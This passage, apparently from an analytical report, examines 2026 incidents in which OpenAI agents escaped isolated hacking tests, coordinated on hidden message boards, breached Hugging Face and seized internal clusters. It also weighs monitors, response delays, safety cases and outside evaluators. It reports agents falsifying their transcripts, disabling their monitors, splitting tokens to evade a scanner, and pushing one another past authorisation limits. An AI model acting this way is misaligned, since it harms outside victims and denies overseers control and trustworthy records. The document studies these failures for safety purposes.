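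Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of situations or misses. A replay without misbehaviour does not necessarily show that the safeguards worked. OpenAI noted that the model might not attempt the same misbehaviour again, partly because its behaviour varies and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect.

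The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried to access other employees' machines without a good reason.

Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but nobody can bound the failure rate without knowing the number of tasks. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

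### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments and, to measure the models' full ability, switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

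OpenAI's technical report dates many of the events to the minute. The "shared service" in this timeline is an internal system that supplied agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to the shared service | No known reaction |
| 12 May | Left a first message there for other agents | No known reaction |
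| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | An alert led responders to the test, and they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known reaction |
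| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

As people investigated further, they dated the start of the failure earlier. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relayed a Reuters timeline that put the first escape attempts on 9 July. OpenAI's August account begins on 12 May, when an agent asked any others to upload a file missing from its task. The technical report also lists the file from 20 April, although an observer could have learned very little from a stray file.

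The detection delay depends on who could have acted. The internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access about two weeks after the first message. If that team could have had the runs stopped, the detection delay was 14 days and the next eight weeks were a failure to respond. But the leaders responsible for the response in July still did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

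Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI went slightly further in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), writing that the signals should have triggered one.

One of those signals was an alert on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons, but unintended hacking is easy to mistake for expected behaviour during a hacking test. The tool had correctly detected a real failure, and people reviewed it and let it continue,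 so the error would not appear in the tool's miss rate or false-alarm rate.

### Why the July repair did not hold

After the shared service failed, responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and rebuilt the service. According to the technical report, the rebuilt service was online early on 6 July, but the blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July. Either way, the repair did not last long. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

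A check on 6 July would have found three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, which would have been reassuring. But even if the attempts were independent trials of a single method, three failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and they would not show whether methods that no agent had yet tried would work.

The repair also left the agents unchanged. The ones that created the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. That model had learned to look for places to leave messages, and wiping the old messages when the service was rebuilt did not change this. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for solving a task by forbidden means, such as tampering with the systems around them. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised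 messages both became more common as the run went on.

The test itself was part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent was allowed to work on a task, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

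METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but what they had read about the test led them to expect a further check on how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

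The investigation also measured how agents influenced one another, which smaller experiments had not done. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One had paused because it judged the next step to be unauthorised, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An individual agent's objections therefore gave some protection, but not much, because other agents could persuade it or continue without it.

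### From the alert to the shutdown

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

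OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice if the agents had not attacked its own systems. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no visible link to Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The response time is the *R* in the earlier condition that *D* + *R* must be smaller than *W*, and it was long enough for the damage to grow considerably.

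Containment continued after the first shutdown. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model. They had regained administrator control with material that the earlier agents had left behind, so quarantining the first model would not have been enough.

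The technical report states that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not make the code secret again.

### Replaying the attack with new monitors

OpenAI had monitors that might have caught the incident. It was already using models to read the reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests. Blocking the agents' hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability, but a monitor could have alerted people without interfering with the test.

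In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. That would have been more than enough time for a response as fast as the one on 19 July.

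There are reasons to discount the result. During its investigation, OpenAI had deliberately improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the July attack was no longer an unfamiliar case. A fairer test would use a failure that the monitors' designers had never seen. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

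The timing is also unclear. Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and 30 hours before that is late on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached the internet almost two days earlier. "More than 30 hours" may be a cautious figure. Otherwise, either OpenAI was counting from a later escape or its improved monitors missed the first one.

In this replay, the monitors read a fixed record, whereas in OpenAI's replay with its long-running model, the model acted again and might have behaved differently. A fixed record reproduces the original behaviour exactly, but it can't show how the agents would have reacted to an interruption or what people would have done with the alert. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying it believes its responders would have had time to interrupt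 the agents, but they also had time after the alert on 27 June.

For this reason, the new rule for responders may matter as much as the new monitors. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause, provided the system rated it as severe enough.

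OpenAI ran two further experiments on the safeguards its customers have. An automatic reviewer, similar in purpose to Claude Code's classifier, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions when they ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's commercial products. These results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that the agents its customers use are much less likely to behave this way, but the failure occurred in a part of the company that lacked those safeguards.

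### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at its offices, and METR took no payment. The researchers are the main outside source on what the agents did and why, but they could not assess how well OpenAI had protected its systems or responded.

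OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigation did not cover three questions from a standard that METR had proposed for such investigations, including how the behaviour arose in training.

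OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, including some they already had. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a joint project, but they learned from the larger set that it was the name of an agent, whose successor had handed out hundreds of assignments. By the end, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

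Nobody could read all of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them, spending about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The model once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and it described a plainly deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

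In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. This matters for every safeguard that depends on trajectories, because an agent able to rewrite the record could mislead both the monitor and the investigator.

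Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports objections to the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. These criticisms mainly concern the questions the investigators were not allowed to ask. But the investigators are unusually open about their uncertainty when they report on the agents' behaviour in the week of the attack, and they give many details that are unflattering to OpenAI.

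### Failures that came to light later

Another group of OpenAI agents, working on timed research tasks, used a public wiki to pass each other answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 of their posts on the site, a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years.

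The first post appeared on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. These dates suggest the activity lasted about four weeks, although Nolan puts it at roughly two months. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the posts, but if those visitors were its staff investigating the agents, some people in the company knew about the secret coordination two weeks before the July repair. The public learned of the episode in early September, when outside researchers published the deleted pages and OpenAI confirmed what had happened.

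OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications, whereas it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The agents behaved similarly in both cases, but the damage differed, and with it the department that dealt with the failure and the speed of disclosure.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. For most of the sites, nobody has established which company ran the agents.

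Other developers found failures when they reviewed past tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach therefore stayed out of public view for at least three months. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release. Retrospective reviews can uncover what live monitoring missed, but by then it is too late for the affected organisations to interrupt the attack.

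### A breach flagged within 15 minutes

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past a control and reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The expanded monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this kind of training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened the controls.

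This is better evidence for the new monitors than the replay, because the failure was real and nobody knew in advance that it would happen. It was also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI had been improving its monitors since July to detect exactly this kind of behaviour, escaping to the internet. The alert came after the model had escaped, so it limited the breach but didn't prevent it. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling parts of several clusters. An 18-minute delay leaves time to interrupt an attack like that, but it's far too long to prevent a single deletion or a file leak.

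According to Diario TI, the new system first uses lightweight detectors to scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. When they flag something, a second model reads the recent conversation. More thorough automated investigators then examine the cases that remain before a person receives an alert. OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag, which lets it estimate how much they miss. The estimate leaves out anything the second model fails to recognise.

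Agents can interfere with their own monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that agents switched off or removed monitoring during two internal coding jobs in October.

### The delays compared

| Failure | From first sign until someone able to act knew | From then until people stopped or undid it | From then until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
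| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days | About 2 days | Within about 2 days |
| Replit's deletion | Within about a day | Within days, from a backup | Almost at once, by the user |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Hugging Face, counted from the internal team's observation | About 14 days | 54 days | 56 days |
| Hugging Face, counted from the alert on 19 July | 68 days | 5.5 hours to begin; 10 days to find the last model version | 2 days |
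| Wiki posts, if OpenAI learned of them on 21 June | 28 days | 1 day | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Not published | Not published | At least 3 months after the first breach |
| Breach of 20 September | 18 minutes | Not published | About 5 days |

The two rows for Hugging Face describe the same events but date detection differently. If detection is dated from the alert, OpenAI took a long time to notice the problem and then responded fairly quickly. If it is dated from the internal team's observation, OpenAI noticed within two weeks but took nearly eight more weeks to stop the agents. Better monitors shorten delays in noticing, while delays in responding call for clear rules about who must be told of a problem and who can stop a run.

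### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Failures that take longer to detect also take longer to enter the table, so the drop from 68 days in July to 18 minutes in September may not mean that detection is improving. A failure that began on 20 September and stayed hidden for 68 days would not be discovered until 27 November. The most recent failures on any list will therefore tend to be the ones that people caught quickly, and failures that nobody ever notices will not be listed at all.

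An outsider's involvement makes publication more likely. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Lemkin publicly described the deletion of his database, and researchers reconstructed the wiki posts from the site's edit history. If a similar failure stayed within a company's own servers, there would be no outsider to report it. The sample therefore probably overrepresents failures that extended beyond a company's own systems.

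Companies also choose what to disclose about incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of cases from the previous six months. This should reveal more of the failures that harm nobody outside the company, but OpenAI still decides which ones to investigate and describe. Selective disclosure also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. OpenAI dominates the record of 2026 partly because its agents did serious damage and partly because it published a detailed timeline. A developer that kept poor logs or never reviewed its old tests would have fewer known incidents.

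The bias can also make safeguards look worse than they are. When a permission rule stops an agent from deleting a database, the blocked command is logged, but there is usually nothing to investigate. Published incidents can show that a kind of failure is possible and how long it went unnoticed in a particular case. Nobody can use them to calculate how often agents fail or what share of failures the safeguards stop, because they leave out successful tasks and prevented failures.

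## Safety cases: what would have to be shown

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The retailer could use one to decide whether to let its own agent run tonight, which it can't decide from other companies' incidents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries, where they have to be structured and defensible.

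A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the agent cannot delete orders". The argument might be that the agent reaches the database only through a read-only account, and that the database blocks deletions from such accounts. The evidence would be the account's settings and a log of blocked attempts. A good case also lists the findings that would overturn it, such as the discovery that the agent can read a file containing the password to a more powerful account.

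The writers must also decide what the case covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and state the conditions in which they expect it to work. If the retailer draws the boundary around the model alone, nobody will look for the password file. If the retailer includes its customers' email systems, it will be responsible for things it can't control. Long adds that safety cases usually concern intended use and leave out attackers. That would be a serious gap for an agent that reads support tickets written by strangers.

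Work on a safety case continues from the start of development until the system is retired, so adding a new model or tool means reopening the case. Long is skeptical that the safety case method transfers easily to highly capable AI, because applying it soon raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models in training had reached the internet, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new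 level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines under which agents and people would check the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. Developers would track how often the model recognises tests and set the rates at which this would block further progress.

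Several items match failures from the summer. Developers would use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own isolated environments, including every service the model could touch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reached the internet through such a service. Developers would also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. A live monitor, tuned to miss as little as possible, would alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

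The guidelines also call for written dissents describing how the plan could fail, and for sign-off by the developer's research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, would ideally give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but he distrusts their reliance on listing risks and doesn't think that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

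The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so their largest omission is deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, partly fills this gap. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

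OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. In July, responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests. The 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order, which may have been most of the delay in July.

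### Other proposals and a case against them

An earlier proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), has a wider scope. Developers would explain why a system is safe enough to develop or to deploy, which includes applying it to particular real-world tasks. But the proposal doesn't count companies that build products on somebody else's model as developers. Such a safety case could therefore cover the model inside the retailer's agent without anyone examining the database account that the engineer gave the agent.

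The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shares OpenAI's concern about training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices that could later become formal standards, rather than impose requirements on developers.

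Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. He considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. He objects that this rule takes effect too late, because a dangerous model could be stolen before it is deployed. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. For now, he would prefer blunt limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research.

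The objection about timing only partly applies to OpenAI's proposal, because the proposal covers training. The proposal does not yet have a good answer to the objection about judgement. The retailer is in a better position because its agent can do only limited harm, and much of its case can rest on databases and backups instead of on a language model's intentions.

### A worked case for the retailer's agent

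Suppose the retailer gives its coding agent write access again and wants to rely on monitoring and repair. The main claim of its safety case is that when engineers use the agent to maintain sales reports, the company will not permanently lose any order record it still needs. The case covers the model version, the harness, the database account, the monitor, the backups and the people on call. The retailer keeps backups for seven days, and once a month the finance department checks the orders against its own invoices.

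Each of the five conditions for repair becomes a claim with a test. The thresholds are illustrative, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim | Test | Illustrative threshold | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor notices destructive mistakes | Compare its flags with losses that finance finds from the invoices | Miss rate of at most 10% | A kind of loss that it never flags |
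| People stop the agent in time | Plant deletions in a copy of the database, without warning staff, including at weekends | Detection and response within two days in 95% of cases | An alert that sits unread over a holiday |
| The retailer can undo the damage | Restore a backup every month, and try every forbidden action from the agent's account | All orders back within four hours, and every forbidden action refused | A permitted change that triggers an email to customers |
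| Engineers have found the cause | Rerun the task with the suspected cause present and then absent | Failure at least ten times as common when it is present | The same failure rate without it |
| The repair works in new situations | Run 300 cases that its authors have never seen | No destructive mistakes | Any such mistake, or a change of model |

The monitor's miss rate has to be estimated from failures that someone found without the monitor. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the monitor would have to catch 29 such failures in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, it would have to catch 45 out of 46. The retailer can't wait for that many real losses, so someone outside the monitoring team should plant most of the failures in the copy. Real failures should be counted separately, since planted ones may be easier to notice.

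A few real failures can still give a rough idea of how many have escaped everyone. Suppose the monitor flags 20 real mistakes in a year, finance finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The monitor therefore missed 2 of finance's 10, or 20%, which is over the limit. If the two methods find mistakes independently, the estimated total is

20 × 10 / 8 = 25

The two lists contain 22 different mistakes, which leaves about three that neither method found. If both methods tend to miss the same subtle losses, the true total is higher.

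It would take 59 successful response drills in a row to show that people respond in time in at least 95% of cases, which is more than one drill a week for a year. A company that accepts a 90% threshold would need 29.

Testing the suspected cause needs less work. An engineer could run the original task on the copy 50 times with the phrase "old orders" and 50 times with the exact orders listed. If the agent deletes needed records in 20 runs with the vague phrase and 2 with the list, the wording was probably a large part of the cause. If the numbers are about equal, it wasn't, and she should test another explanation, such as the agent mistaking the live database for a test copy.

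When testing the repair, it matters most who writes the test cases. Apollo's second test of Claude Code's classifier is a good model because Anthropic had never had access to the attacks in it. The retailer's test cases should also cover requests that don't involve databases, such as tidying up a folder of scanned receipts.

The main claim could still fail even if all five claims pass. By the rule of three, a failure rate as high as 1% is still plausible after 300 cases without a failure. At that rate, if engineers give the agent 2,000 database tasks a year, it could make 20 destructive mistakes, and a monitor that misses 10% of them would miss two. Finance might find those two at the end of the month, but backups are kept for only seven days, so the ones needed to restore the data would usually be gone.

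The retailer could try to prove that the agent fails less often. Limiting the monitor's misses to one in ten years would require a failure rate of at most 0.05%, and showing that takes 6,000 cases without a failure. The retailer could instead keep its backups for 60 days, so that the monthly check happens before they are deleted. This works as long as the invoices cover every order, is far cheaper, and doesn't depend on the model. If the agent can do its job with a read-only account, most of the safety case becomes unnecessary.

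### The dispute over learning from deployment

People who build agents disagree most about finding the cause of a failure and showing that the repair keeps working. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must learn some of what they need from limited, monitored use.

For example, OpenAI's long-running model got past a security scanner by splitting an access token into two disguised pieces and rejoining them only when the program ran. Developers would probably not have thought to write a test for that in advance. Besides blocking the trick, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. After it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI reports that improving the model's performance on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in actual use, but gives no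 figures.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing access and for its candour, and accepts that releasing models in small steps brings early warnings. But he objects to how OpenAI responded to the warning, and thinks a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The model knew it was getting around a restriction and did so to finish its task, and he finds it hard to believe that forgetfulness was the real reason. Most of the new safeguards catch such attempts without removing the inclination to make them, so a more capable model should be expected to find more gaps.

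He also thinks developers have been lucky to get any warnings from models. This model openly told its user what it was doing. If a model often behaves this way, he suggests, developers might need to abandon the training run and rethink the approach, because further training could teach the model to hide what it is doing. He admits that this standard is extremely hard to meet at present.

OpenAI's best reply is that waiting for a full explanation is also risky. If nobody uses the model, its unknown failures stay undiscovered and may first appear in a later, more capable model. Layered safeguards can work even if no single layer is perfect. OpenAI can also point to models it withheld instead of patching and releasing them. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was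 more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pushed ahead without asking permission.

The cancellation is evidence for both sides. Testing caught the problem before customers had the model, which is how the process should work. But the long-running model had also exceeded its authority, and two months after OpenAI described its repairs, the same kind of failure was worse in a new model than in the one before it. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that the underlying cause was still there, although the models and their training differed.

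David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, similarly believes that fixing problems as they appear is bound to fail once agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one human error from becoming a disaster.

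Mowshowitz concedes that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, so part of the dispute is measurable. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction 40 times in 10,000 sessions and succeeds 20 times. After a repair, it succeeds once. If it still tries 38 times, the safeguards have improved but the model has hardly changed. If it tries twice, the repair may have made the model less inclined to try, or the model may have become better at hiding its attempts. To tell which, the developer would need to test the model in new situations and check evidence from the affected systems as well as the model's own account.

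The published replay results for OpenAI's long-running model cover what the safeguards caught, but not how often the model tried. Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. Aviation already collects reports of near misses along with accidents.

### Investigating the cause

After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants investigators to answer.

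Investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should also find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour by rewarding it, and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably deal with that.

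To do this, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also train versions of the model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was closer to the narrow kind.

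Investigators can mistake a benign failure for misalignment or miss real misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action doesn't prove that a model knowingly worked against its developer. Researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

Investigators need complete transcripts partly because agents can falsify records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Any OpenAI employee can propose publishing a case, but technical staff at the company make the decision.

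### Evaluators inside the companies

Investigations start after something has gone wrong, but an evaluator who already works inside a company could examine its safety case beforehand. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines the agreements in detail.

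| Evaluator | First task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
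| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work is structured as a safety case. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single clear counterexample could overturn the claim about internal use.

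The terms for publishing Apollo's findings are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will at least know where evidence is missing, although they may not be able to judge how much it matters.

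Some of the evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. METR has a similar problem because it depends on OpenAI for access, which critics pointed out after the Hugging Face investigation.

Employees who work with evaluators can be vulnerable too. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outsiders in ways that used to be normal.

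Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter describes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI keeps the details private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who don't know what they may share with an evaluator are likely to share less.

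Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outside organisation with access is another possible route for an attacker. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained. An evaluator holding an unreleased model or its training data would be a more attractive target.

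That concern can justify restricting the information evaluators take away, but it is a weaker reason for restricting the questions they may ask. Mowshowitz objects that the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, that the company limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator could therefore confirm that a monitor raises the right alerts without learning whether the people on call stop the run.
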